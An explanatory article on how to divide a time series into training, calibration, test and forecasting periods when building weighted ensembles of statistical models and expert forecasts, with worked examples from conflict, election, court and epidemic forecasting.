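# Choosing calibration and test periods for forecast ensembles that combine expert judgement and statistical models

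## What the training, calibration, test and forecasting periods are

A forecast ensemble is a single forecast that combines several forecasts of the same outcome, usually as a weighted average. Each of these component forecasts may come from a statistical model, an expert or a panel of experts. Suppose a regression model puts the chance of an insurgency in some country next month at 20%, and a specialist on that country puts it at 50%. A simple average, which weights them equally, gives 35%. A weight of 0.8 on the model and 0.2 on the specialist gives 26%.

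Analysts usually derive such weights from the components' past performance. Past data are also needed to fit the regression model's coefficients and to check the finished ensemble against outcomes that played no part in building it. A flexible model can closely match the data used to fit it and still forecast badly, and weights can fail in the same way. Analysts therefore divide the record into consecutive periods and use each for only one of these purposes.

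### Origins, horizons and the four periods

The forecast origin is the date on which someone makes a forecast, and so the last date whose information the forecast may use. The horizon is the time from the origin to the outcome. A forecast of conflict in January 2016 that rests on data through November 2015 has a horizon of two months. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, define the origin in much the same way, but use "horizon" for the whole period that a forecast covers.

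Analysts use the training period to estimate the parameters of the statistical models. They then keep those parameters fixed and have the models forecast a later calibration period. They compare these forecasts with the outcomes to set the ensemble weights and to correct components whose forecasts tend to be too high or too low. In the test period, they keep the parameters, weights and corrections fixed and use the outcomes only to measure error. The forecasting period is the actual future, for which outcomes are not yet known.

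| Period | What its outcomes determine | What analysts hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Model parameters | The form of each model |
| Calibration | Ensemble weights and corrections | Model parameters |
| Test | The measured error of the ensemble | Parameters, weights and corrections |
| Forecasting | Nothing when the forecast goes out | Everything |

A forecast is out-of-sample if the outcome it predicts was not used to fit, weight or select whatever produced it. In the calibration period, the components' forecasts are out-of-sample but the ensemble's are not, because its weights were set using that period's outcomes. Hewamalage and colleagues report that forecasters commonly use the term more loosely, for evaluations on either the calibration or the test period.

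One period usually contains many origins. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) has a test period of 359 days, from 24 June 2024 to 17 June 2025, with an origin every seven days. At each of the 48 origins, every model forecasts the next 30 days for 38 houses, which makes 54,720 forecasts per model.

With many origins, some forecasts start in one period and end in the next, so the design needs a rule for assigning them to a period. ViEWS, a system that forecasts political violence in Africa, assigns each forecast by the date of its outcome, according to its documentation page *TimePartitioning*. The January 2016 forecast above therefore belongs to a test period that starts in January 2016, even though its origin falls in the calibration period.

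In ViEWS, the ensemble weights stay fixed between calibration and testing, but the model parameters do not. Hegre, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *ViEWS2020*, train their models on January 1990 to December 2012 and set the weights on January 2013 to December 2015. They then refit the models to both periods together before testing on 2016 to 2018. For real forecasts they move these periods forward, training on data up to December 2015, calibrating on 2016 to 2018 and forecasting January 2020 to December 2022. They leave out 2019 because they end calibration at the last full release of the conflict data. The years 2016 to 2018 therefore test one version of the ensemble and supply the weights for the next. Strictly speaking, the test score evaluates the procedure rather than the ensemble that issues the live forecasts, which has newer parameters and weights and which nobody has scored yet.

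### Two meanings of "calibration", and several names for one period

A calibration period is a stretch of dates. Forecasters also call a set of forecasts "calibrated" when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues (2005) write in *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles* that events with a declared probability P should happen a proportion P of the time in the long run.

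They started with an ensemble of five weather forecasts for the Pacific Northwest that failed this standard. If the five forecasts and the observation all came from the same distribution, the observation would be equally likely to fall in any of the six intervals into which the forecasts divide the number line. Four of those intervals lie between the lowest and highest forecasts, so that range should have contained 66.7% of observations. It contained only 29% of the temperatures and 54% of the pressures, because the forecasts were much closer to one another than to the observed values.

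Forecasts can be calibrated in this sense without being useful. *Calibeating* (2022) gives the example of a place where it rains only on odd days. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on odd days and 0% on even days, while another gives 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The two differ in sharpness, which Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, define as the concentration of the forecasts themselves. They advise aiming for the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated.

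The two meanings of "calibration" are easy to confuse because analysts often use a calibration period to make forecasts better calibrated. But an ensemble whose weights were set using a calibration period can still be poorly calibrated, so that events it gives a 70% chance happen only half the time.

Studies use different names for the same period, and sometimes the same name for different periods. Many authors call the data used to set the ensemble weights the "validation period", including Montgomery, Hollenbach and Ward (2012) in *Improving Predictions Using Ensemble Bayesian Model Averaging*. The manual page for their software, R Documentation's *Calibrate an ensemble Bayesian Model Averaging model*, calls the same data the "calibration period", and *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014), a later application of the method, uses "calibration data". Raftery and colleagues use "training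 period". In *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025), the "calibration partition" is for experiments and tuning and the "validation partition" is for the final evaluation, so "validation" there refers to the test. Readers can identify a period more reliably by how the author used the outcomes than by its label.

### Three scores

The simplest measure of how far a forecast of a quantity was from the outcome is the squared error, which is the square of the difference between the two. If the forecast vote share is 52% and the actual share is 55%, the squared error is 3² = 9.

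The Brier score applies the same idea to probabilities. It is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, with outcomes coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The two rain forecasters score 0 and 0.25, a difference that calibration alone does not show.

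*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains that the score is also proper, meaning that forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting anything other than their true belief. Someone who believes an event has a probability of 0.7 and reports 0.7 expects a score of 0.21. Reporting 1.0 instead worsens the expected score to 0.30. A proper score matters a good deal when some of the ensemble's components are people, who may know how the analyst will score them.

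Forecasts of counts, such as hospital admissions, often arrive as a median with a few intervals around it. The weighted interval score handles that format, and *EpiFlow* (2026) describes it as the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, build it up from the score of one interval. Take a central interval from *l* to *u* that should contain the outcome *y* with probability 1 − α. Its interval score is

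$$IS_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0),$$

that is, the width of the interval plus a penalty for any outcome outside it. The penalty grows with the distance of the miss and with the confidence of the interval. With a median *m* and *K* intervals, the weighted interval score is

$$WIS = \frac{1}{K+\frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,IS_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

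If a forecast has a median of 100 and an 80% interval from 80 to 130, and the outcome is 150, the interval score is 50 + 10 × 20 = 250. The weighted interval score is (25 + 25)/1.5 ≈ 33.3. It would have been about 6.7 if the outcome had been 110. If the forecaster gives a median and no intervals, the formula reduces to the absolute error. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected pandemic forecasts from many teams, asked for a median and eleven intervals.

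### A first case: insurgency in 29 countries

Montgomery and colleagues used training, calibration and test periods, but no forecasting period, in a study of insurgency in 29 countries in the area of the US Pacific Command. They combined three statistical models using ensemble Bayesian model averaging (EBMA), which weights each component by the probability it assigned to the outcomes of the calibration period. They trained the models on January 1999 to December 2007, set the weights on January 2008 to December 2009 (696 observations), and tested on the twelve months of 2010 (348 observations). Each observation is one country in one month.

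The ensemble's component models were deliberately chosen to be uneven in quality. One was a mixed-effects regression, which lets some effects vary between groups of observations. Another, from the firm Strategic Analysis Enterprises, was a logistic regression on 27 variables drawn from news reports. The last was a crude logistic regression on population, economic growth, minorities at risk and regime type.

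| Forecast | Weight | Brier score, calibration period | Brier score, test period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-effects model | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Strategic Analysis Enterprises model | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Crude logistic model | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| EBMA ensemble | – | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Simple average | – | – | 0.052 |

The ensemble's score of 0.04 in 2010 is a better guide to its accuracy than its 0.04 in the calibration period, which is not out-of-sample. There was no insurgency in 89.9% of the 2010 observations, and there was one in the other 35 country-months. A forecaster who knew that rate in advance and gave a 10% probability of insurgency every time would have scored 0.09, and the crude model did no better.

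The mixed-effects model received 0.85 of the total weight, although its Brier score in the calibration period was slightly worse than that of the model that received 0.14. Montgomery and colleagues found that the mixed-effects model ranked cases very well but gave high probabilities to many country-months without an insurgency. It was badly calibrated, in the sense that its probabilities didn't match observed frequencies. EBMA also fits a correction to each component on the calibration data before averaging, which helps most when a model ranks cases well but its probabilities are too high. This correction is probably why the mixed-effects model received the largest weight, though the published figures don't isolate the effect.

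EBMA beat the simple average on this test, but by less than Montgomery and colleagues suggest when they write that simple averages do not perform well against it. The simple average had a better Brier score than every component, even though it gave a third of its weight to a nearly useless model and applied no corrections. EBMA's score of 0.04 is rounded, so its lead over the simple average's 0.052 could be anywhere from 0.007 to 0.017. That lead also comes from one year, in which the same few countries may account for most of the insurgency months.

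Montgomery and colleagues give no formula for their choice of nine years, two years and one year. For studies like theirs, they say, the only general rule is "it depends". They cite the statistics textbook of Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, which says that no general rule fixes the relative sizes because the answer depends on how much signal the data carry and how large the training sample is. The textbook does mention 50% for training and 25% for each of the other two sets as a typical split, on a page that Sheldon (2014) reproduces for students in *Methodology*. That advice assumes plentiful data and a random division, but randomly dividing dated observations would let a model train on days later than those it is tested on. The insurgency study uses 75%, 17% and 8% of its months for the three periods, and the ViEWS evaluation uses roughly 79%, 10% and 10%.

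### Where experts fit

All three components in the insurgency study were statistical models, but the same article also combines an algorithm with legal experts' predictions of US Supreme Court votes. Montgomery and colleagues treat the time over which experts gained their experience as an implicit training period. An analyst therefore needs expert forecasts only for the calibration period and after.

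This works as bookkeeping, and it avoids having to ask a specialist for ten years of practice forecasts. But an expert's training period has no recorded end. An analyst can fit a regression to data through 2007 and have it forecast 2008 as if from that date, at any time and as often as necessary, but a specialist who lived through 2008 can't do the same. Experts also keep learning, so by 2010 an expert whose weight is based on forecasts from 2008 and 2009 has up to two more years of experience, and possibly a different view of the country. Models change between periods too, as they do when Hegre and colleagues refit theirs, but the analyst decides when to change them and which data to use. With experts, the analyst has only the forecasts they made, on the dates they made them.

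## How weights are learned, and why from forecasts made in advance

To set weights, an analyst lists every outcome in the calibration period beside each component's forecast of it. The formulas that turn this list into weights differ in how they handle biased components and components that make the same mistakes, but they all assume that the components could have made the listed forecasts at the time. If a model's listed forecasts are closer to the outcomes than any it could have made then, the model gets too much weight.

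### Weights from past errors

Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger data. They used the sets' past errors to weight them, and the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set. They thought it unwise to keep only the better of two forecasts, as they observed most people do, because the discarded one nearly always contains some useful independent information.

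Suppose that both forecasts are unbiased, that their errors have variances σ₁² and σ₂², and that the correlation between the errors is ρ. If the first forecast has weight *w*, the expected squared error of the combination is

$$w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2,$$

which is smallest when

$$w = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - \rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

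If the errors are uncorrelated, each forecast's weight is proportional to the inverse of its squared error. For *K* components with mean squared errors MSE₁ to MSE_K in the calibration period, the inverse-error weights are

$$w_k = \frac{1/MSE_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} 1/MSE_j}.$$

Correlation between the forecasts' errors can change the best weights a lot. With squared errors of 4 and 2, the less accurate forecast should get a weight of 0.33 if the correlation is zero, 0.18 if it is 0.5 and −0.18 if it is 0.8. A negative weight can be correct in principle, but it depends on a correlation that the analyst has to estimate from the same short record. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, describes two large comparisons in which weights calculated without correlations did better than weights calculated with them.

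Analysts also base weights on other measures of error. *Recovery-Informed Forecasting Strategy Enhancement* (2026) trains 17 models on data from before 2018 and drops the four whose errors in 2018 and 2019 were by far the largest. It weights the other 13 by the inverse of their mean absolute percentage error in those two years. A model with twice the error of another gets half its weight, rather than the quarter it would get if the errors were squared, so the weights are more even.

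### Weights from a regression

An analyst can also regress the outcomes on the forecasts and use the coefficients as weights:

$$y_t = w_0 + w_1 f_{1t} + \dots + w_K f_{Kt} + \varepsilon_t.$$

Granger and Ramanathan (1984), in *Improved methods of combining forecasts*, considered three versions. One omits the constant *w*₀ and forces the weights to sum to one, which reproduces the optimal weights of Bates and Granger. Another also omits the constant but leaves the weights free. The version they preferred estimates the constant and leaves the weights free, so it can correct components whose forecasts are consistently too high or too low.

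Letting the weights sum to something other than one can make the ensemble biased or less efficient. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025) explain in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* that if the components are unbiased, weights that sum to one keep the ensemble unbiased. If there is no constant and the weights sum to 0.9, the ensemble is a tenth too low even when every component is exactly right. In *Linear constraints and the efficiency of combined forecasts*, Clemen (1986) replied to Granger and Ramanathan that restrictions can make forecasts more efficient, and found small gains for forecasts of gross national product.

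Many analysts also rule out negative weights. According to *Forecast combinations*, regressions with non-negative weights have been at least as accurate as the simple average, while unrestricted regressions do very badly when there are many components, because they estimate many weights from few outcomes.

### The EBMA mixture

The regression above produces a single number for each outcome. EBMA produces a whole probability distribution, as a weighted average of one distribution per component. In the notation of Raftery and colleagues, the mixture density is

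$$p(y \mid f_1,\dots,f_K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, g_k(y \mid f_k).$$

Here *g*ₖ is the distribution of the outcome if component *k* is the best one, and *w*ₖ is the probability that it is the best one. For temperature, Raftery and colleagues take *g*ₖ to be a normal distribution with mean *a*ₖ + *b*ₖ*f*ₖ and a variance σ² that all components share. They first estimate *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ by regressing the outcomes on each component's forecasts, which corrects that component's bias. They then look for the weights and the variance that make the observed outcomes most probable, that is, the values that maximise

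$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, g_k(y_t \mid f_{kt}).$$

No formula gives the maximum directly. They find it with the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which starts from a guess and alternates between two steps. The expectation step divides the credit for each outcome among the components:

$$\hat z_{kt} = \frac{w_k\, g_k(y_t \mid f_{kt})}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\, g_i(y_t \mid f_{it})}.$$

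The maximisation step sets each weight to the component's average share of the credit and re-estimates the variance:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \hat z_{kt}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat z_{kt}\,(y_t - a_k - b_k f_{kt})^2.$$

The two steps repeat until the values barely change. Each round makes the observed outcomes more probable under the model, but the algorithm can stop at a local maximum, so the result can depend on the starting guess.

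Montgomery and colleagues adapted the method to events that either happen or don't. Here *g*ₖ is the probability that component *k* gave to what happened, after a logistic regression has corrected its forecasts. There is no variance to estimate, so one round is short enough to work by hand. Suppose a model and an expert gave the following corrected probabilities of insurgency in four months, and both start with a weight of 0.5.

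| Month | Insurgency | Model's forecast | Expert's forecast | Model's probability for what happened | Expert's probability for what happened | Model's share of credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| 2 | No | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| 3 | No | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.30 |

In month 2, the model's share is (0.5 × 0.9)/(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75. Its four shares average 0.4625, which becomes its new weight, and the expert's weight rises to 0.5375. A second round lowers the model's weight to 0.43, and it eventually settles at about 0.31. Inverse-error weights based on the two Brier scores, 0.2875 for the model and 0.195 for the expert, would have given the model a weight of 0.40.

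A component's EBMA weight depends on how much it adds to the other components as well as on its accuracy. Montgomery and colleagues also combined six well-known models of US presidential elections. For the 2004 election, Alan Abramowitz's model had the smallest errors of the six on the data used for weighting, but its weight was 0.00. Its values had correlations of 0.94 and 0.96 with those of two other models, so it added little to them. The largest weight, 0.48, went to Ray Fair's model, which then missed the 2004 result by 4.8 percentage points, more than any of the others.

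### Why fitted values understate forecast errors

Montgomery and colleagues had too few elections for separate training and calibration periods, so they fitted each model to all the earlier elections it covered. They then weighted each model by how closely it matched the elections since 1952, many of which it had been fitted to. They acknowledge this overlap but argue that it matters less because the models are simple. A model's values for outcomes in its own training data are called fitted values, and the errors in those values are called in-sample errors or residuals. Montgomery and colleagues also report errors from out-of-sample tests, in which they forecast each election from 1976 to 2008 using only earlier ones. The table compares the in-sample and out-of-sample errors by root mean squared error, in percentage points of the vote.

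| Election model | Fitted values, 1952–2004 | Out-of-sample forecasts, 1976–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Campbell | 1.65 | 2.74 |
| Abramowitz | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| Hibbs | 1.92 | 2.81 |
| Fair | 2.22 | 4.01 |
| Lewis-Beck and Tien | 1.61 | 2.27 |
| Erikson and Wlezien | 2.81 | 2.88 |

The comparison is rough because the columns cover different elections and the early forecasts were based on less data, but every model did worse out-of-sample, and by very different amounts. The squared error of Fair's model more than tripled, while that of Erikson and Wlezien's hardly changed. Inverse-error weights would give Erikson and Wlezien's model 7% of the total weight if calculated from the first column and 15% if calculated from the second. The EBMA ensemble still beat all six models, with an error of 1.72, although averaging alone might account for that.

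Fitted values come out too close to the training outcomes because fitting selects the coefficients that best match those outcomes, including whatever was accidental in them. In an ordinary linear regression with *p* coefficients, *n* observations and noise of variance σ², the expected squared error is σ²(1 − *p*/*n*) on the training data and σ²(1 + *p*/*n*) on new outcomes with the same inputs. With five coefficients and 300 months of data, the two errors differ by about 3%. With 36 coefficients, 60 months and a noise variance of 2.5, the expected squared error is 1 on the training data and 4 on the new outcomes.

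Analysts can add the missing error back in some cases. Zou and colleagues describe Mallows' criterion, which chooses the weights that minimize the in-sample squared error plus a penalty of 2σ² for each coefficient. This penalty is the expected gap between the two errors in the formula above, summed over all observations. But the criterion works only for linear models, and many ensembles include nonlinear components.

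### Stacking

Choosing the weights that best fit the training data can produce useless weights. *Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions* (2023) notes that, for a series of increasingly complex models, this method gives all the weight to the most complex one. That model can fit the training outcomes most closely, whether or not it forecasts well.

Wolpert (1992), in *Stacked Generalization*, avoids this by learning the weights from predictions for cases the models weren't fitted to. In his main example, he leaves out one case, fits every model to the rest and records each model's prediction for the missing case. After doing this for every case, he uses the predictions and the correct answers to train a second-level model that combines the original models' predictions. He then refits the original models to all the data before they forecast anything new.

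Breiman (1996) turned this into a way to set regression weights. According to *Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions*, he found that unrestricted weights often still overfit, or fitted chance patterns in the data, and that non-negative weights worked better. He thought this was because non-negative weights that sum to one keep the combined forecast between the lowest and highest component forecasts, although requiring them to sum to one made little difference in practice.

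When observations are dated, leaving out one month at a time would let a model learn from months after the one left out. *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) therefore assumes that the models behind the component forecasts were trained only on data from before the first date used for weighting.

Stacking has worked in a real forecasting season. In *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts*, Reich, McGowan and colleagues (2019) chose weights for 21 influenza models using the models' cross-validated performance over seven seasons, and fixed the weights before the 2017/18 season began. Their score is roughly the average probability assigned to values close to the truth, so higher is better. The stacked ensemble scored 0.337 in 2017/18, higher than any of its components, while the simple average that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used as a benchmark scored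 0.321. But more than two-thirds of the benchmark's 28 models weren't in the stacked ensemble, so the difference may be due as much to the choice of models as to the weights.

### A model and an expert in the same ensemble

Expert forecasts recorded before the outcome don't need a held-out procedure like stacking, because their errors are already real forecast errors. A problem arises when the analyst compares them with a model's fitted values, because the model was fitted to those same outcomes.

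In an ensemble made up only of models, understated in-sample errors can cancel out. If every model's in-sample squared error is a quarter of its true squared error, the inverse-error weights are still correct. In an ensemble that mixes models with expert judgement, only the models' errors are understated, so the bias always favours the models.

The model above has a squared error of 1 on its training data and 4 on new data. Suppose an analyst combines it with an expert whose advance forecasts have a squared error of 2, and that both are unbiased and have uncorrelated errors. Using the model's fitted values, the analyst would give it a weight of (1/1)/(1/1 + 1/2) = 2/3 and expect the ensemble to have a squared error of (2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 2 ≈ 0.67. Its actual squared error on new data is (2/3)² × 4 + (1/3)² × 2 = 2.0.

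| How the analyst sets the weights | Weight on the model | Actual squared error |
|---|---|---|
| From the model's fitted values | 2/3 | 2.00 |
| From the model's out-of-sample forecasts | 1/3 | 1.33 |
| Equally, without any data | 1/2 | 1.50 |
| Expert alone | 0 | 2.00 |

The analyst would have done better using no calibration data than using the fitted values. The ensemble is no more accurate than the expert alone, and its actual error is three times what the analyst expects.

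Smaller understatements of the model's error do less harm. If its in-sample error had been 3, its weight would have been 0.4 and the ensemble's actual error 1.36, almost as good as with the correct weights. In this example, weights based on fitted values do worse than equal weights only if the fitted values make the model look better than the expert when it is worse. Assuming uncorrelated errors favours the ensembles, since a model and an expert often rely on the same news. With a correlation of 0.5, the errors in the first three rows of the table become 2.63, 1.96 and 2.21. The order is the same, but the ensemble based on fitted values is now clearly worse than the expert alone, and the one based on out-of-sample forecasts is only slightly better than the expert.

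The Supreme Court application by Montgomery and colleagues avoids the problem because all of its forecasts date from before the rulings. During 2002 and 2003, a research team had collected predictions of the justices' votes from 83 legal experts and from a classification algorithm that used six characteristics of each case. Montgomery and colleagues averaged the experts' predictions for each case and used 395 votes to set the EBMA weights. The experts' average received a weight of 0.68 and the algorithm received 0.32.

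On another 214 votes, the Brier score was 0.23 for the experts, 0.29 for the algorithm and 0.18 for the ensemble. Someone who knew that roughly 70% of those votes were to reverse the lower court could have scored 0.21, better than either component, by forecasting a 30% chance of a vote to affirm every time. The algorithm did worse partly because it could only answer yes or no, so it took the maximum penalty for every miss. Much of the ensemble's gain may therefore come from EBMA's correction of overconfident forecasts, not from its weights.

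### When in-sample errors are good enough

Out-of-sample errors also have a drawback, since an analyst has to set aside some data for training before the first forecast. Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors*, tested whether these errors are worth using despite that drawback. They used a single model's past errors to turn each of its point forecasts into a probability distribution, not to set ensemble weights.

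The researchers used 14,407 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition, each 324 months long, and kept the last 12 months of each for testing. They forecast each series with three standard models: Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA. For the in-sample version, they fitted each model to all the data up to the forecast origin and took its residuals. For the out-of-sample version, they fitted each model to the first 72 months, forecast the next month, added that month to the data, and repeated these steps.

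They then applied four methods to each set of errors. Historical simulation adds the spread of past errors to the new forecast, and conformal prediction does the same with absolute errors. Quantile regression estimates each percentile of the outcome from the forecast, and GARCH describes how the variance of the errors changes over time. The table gives the percentage improvement over each model's default distribution, first in-sample, then out-of-sample. The measure is the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up Brier scores over all possible thresholds.

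| Method | Theta | Exponential smoothing | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | 2.56 / 2.33 | 3.14 / 1.79 | 3.67 / 3.37 |
| Historical simulation | 3.10 / 2.58 | 3.25 / 1.76 | 3.52 / 3.15 |
| Quantile regression | 4.59 / 3.48 | 0.52 / 2.30 | 4.53 / 3.91 |
| GARCH | 2.08 / 1.15 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 2.67 / 1.78 |

The in-sample version did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The out-of-sample version did better only for quantile regression with exponential smoothing, but its margin there, 1.78 percentage points, was larger than any of the in-sample version's margins in the other 11. The in-sample advantage generally grew with the horizon. For exponential smoothing, out-of-sample methods ranked best at horizons of one and three months.

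One likely reason for the result is that the out-of-sample version always had 72 fewer errors to learn from, for example 240 instead of 312 at the last origin before the test months. Zaborowski and colleagues say that this may explain part of the difference. Some of those errors also came from models fitted to only six or seven years of data, and these models may have been less accurate than the one that made the final forecasts. The in-sample residuals, meanwhile, came from models with few parameters and long records, and fitted values understate errors least for such models.

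Zaborowski and colleagues also rescaled the in-sample errors before using them, multiplying the spread of each distribution by the ratio of the model's estimated forecast error to the size of its residuals. The residuals directly determined the shape of the distribution, but its width came from the model's own formula, which adjusts the variance of the residuals for the number of estimated parameters and the horizon. Inverse-error weights depend entirely on the size of the errors, which the rescaling changed, so this result is weak evidence for weighting a model by its raw fitted values.

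Using fitted values may do little harm when a simple model has a long record. With five coefficients and 300 months of data, a true squared error of 4 would appear as about 3.87, and the model in the example above would get a weight of 0.34 instead of 0.33. But the extra data help less in a mixed ensemble, because the model and the expert can be compared on the same outcomes only for months in which the expert made a forecast, however many residuals the model has.

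Refitting a model at every origin also took roughly 200 times as long as the in-sample version, which for ARIMA meant 3.3 minutes per series instead of 1.1 seconds. As Zaborowski and colleagues point out, refitting is unnecessary if someone has stored the forecasts as they were issued. US influenza forecasters already do this. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (2026) sets its weights using forecasts of hospital admissions that 26 to 30 teams submitted each season, so every component's errors come from forecasts made in advance.

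## Dividing the timeline

Most analysts lack an archive of past forecasts like the one the influenza teams built, so they have to recreate them by fitting each model to the data available at some earlier date and having it forecast from there. Their choice of dates determines how many forecasts they have for weighting and testing, and whether anyone could have made those forecasts at the time.

### Why random splits fail

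Outside forecasting, analysts often divide data at random. In k-fold cross-validation, they split the observations into, say, ten random groups, fit the model to nine of them, predict the tenth, and repeat until they have predicted every group. The method assumes the observations left out are independent of the rest. Dated observations usually aren't, because a quarter left out at random tends to have both neighbours in the training data.

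Suppose a quantity changes every quarter by a random amount with a variance of 1. The best forecast of any later quarter is the present value, and its expected squared error is 1 at a horizon of one quarter and 4 at a horizon of four quarters. If a single quarter is missing, the average of the quarters on either side estimates it with an expected squared error of 0.5. A flexible model with the date among its inputs can learn to interpolate in a similar way, so under a random split its measured error may be about 0.5, even though its real error a year ahead would be at least 4.

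For this reason, DHIS2's *Evaluation Pipeline*, which documents software for forecasting disease cases, rules out random splits and uses expanding windows. The economic forecasting package macroforecast offers random folds, but only for replicating studies that used them, and its documentation warns that they are not "time-safe".

Cross-validation is still valid for purely autoregressive models, which forecast a series from its own past values, as long as the models' errors are uncorrelated. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) showed this in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series prediction*. Once a model has extracted everything predictable from those past values, only noise remains, and training on neighbouring quarters doesn't help predict it. In this case, cross-validation has the advantage of testing on every observation, and in their experiments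 it compared well with testing only on the last stretch of data.

The condition is hard to meet at longer horizons. In the example above, four-quarter forecasts made in consecutive quarters share three of their four quarterly changes, so their errors have a correlation of 0.75 even though no better forecast exists. The result also doesn't apply to experts, because an analyst can't remove a random tenth of an expert's experience. An analyst might reasonably use cross-validation inside the training period to choose the settings of an autoregressive model that forecasts one step ahead, but should use forecasts made in time order to set the ensemble's weights and to test it.

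### Fixed splits, expanding windows and rolling windows

A fixed split takes the least computation of the methods that keep the data in chronological order. The analyst picks one date, fits each model once to the data before it, and scores the forecasts for the period after it. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) introduces a model of conflict deaths, trains it on earlier data, and tests it on August 2024 to July 2025.

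With a fixed split, the result depends on what happened in one period. In those twelve months 57,166 people died in the conflict in Ukraine, more than three times as many as in any other country, so one war could determine which model scores best on a measure based on raw death counts. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, warns that an outlier or a sudden change of level can make a poor model look better than a more suitable one. The usual remedy is to forecast from many successive origins.

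With an expanding window, the analyst fits the model to all data up to the first origin, records its forecast, moves the origin forward, adds the new data and fits the model again. A rolling window works the same way, except that the analyst drops the oldest observations as new ones come in, to keep the amount of training data constant.

| Design | Training data at each origin | Fits per model for 34 origins | Main assumption |
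|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed split | The same throughout | 1 | Parameters estimated once stay good enough |
| Expanding window | Everything up to the origin | 34 | Old data still describe the present |
| Rolling window | The latest stretch, of constant length | 34 | Old data mislead more than they help |

The choice between an expanding and a rolling window also affects the ensemble weights. With an expanding window, a model's early calibration errors come from versions fitted to less data than the final one, which counts against models that need a lot of data. With a rolling window, every version is fitted to the same amount of data, so the errors are easier to compare, but each version may be less accurate than if it had been fitted to all the earlier data. The right window length depends on how fast conditions change.

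Analysts can save work by refitting the model less often than they move the forecast origin. An example in macroforecast's documentation moves the origin every month from January 2000 to December 2023 but refits the model only once a year, to the latest 120 months, so 288 origins need only about 24 fits. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) forecasts conflict deaths from only four origins, six months apart, each time using only data up to the origin. Its six-month horizon is a compromise, since three months might be too little notice for a warning system and twelve is probably too far ahead for reliable forecasts of this kind.

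*Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* moves the window only once. It trains on 276 months and tests on the next 36 to choose the model's settings, then trains on all 312 months and tests on another 36 for the final evaluation.

### The gap between periods

When a forecast starts in one period and ends in the next, the safest rule is to assign it to the period in which its outcome becomes known. A four-quarter forecast made in quarter 59 can't affect the weights until quarter 63, because its error isn't known until then.

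Let *h* be the horizon and *d* the delay before someone publishes the outcome. A forecast with origin *s* can help to set the weights used at a later origin *t* only if

$$s + h + d \le t.$$

If *c* is the last calibration origin, testing therefore can't begin before origin *c* + *h* + *d*. The *h* + *d* − 1 origins in between belong to neither period, because their outcomes arrive too late to help set the weights and the weights don't exist yet at those origins. The gap is zero for one-step forecasts with no delay, which may be why it is easy to overlook.

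Sorting forecasts by outcome date doesn't create this gap by itself. The last calibration outcome is in quarter 63, so a forecast made in quarter 60 for quarter 64 would count as a test forecast. But the ensemble would be using weights based on the outcomes of quarters 61 to 63, which nobody knew in quarter 60.

The same condition applies between training and calibration. Forecasting software often calls this gap an embargo. The climate package climagrid, for example, leaves an embargo between training and test data so that outcomes used in training never overlap the inputs of a test forecast.

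### A calendar of 80 quarters

Suppose an analyst has 80 quarters of data, forecasts four quarters ahead and learns each outcome at the end of its quarter. The analyst fits the models at origin 40 and sets the weights from the forecasts made at origins 40 to 59.

| Use | Origins | Outcomes | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1–36 | 5–40 | 36 |
| Gap | 37–39 | 41–43 | 3 |
| Calibration | 40–59 | 44–63 | 20 |
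| Gap | 60–62 | 64–66 | 3 |
| Test | 63–76 | 67–80 | 14 |

The last calibration outcome arrives in quarter 63, so testing starts at origin 63. The 20-year record ends in quarter 80, so the last test origin is 76, which leaves 14 test forecasts.

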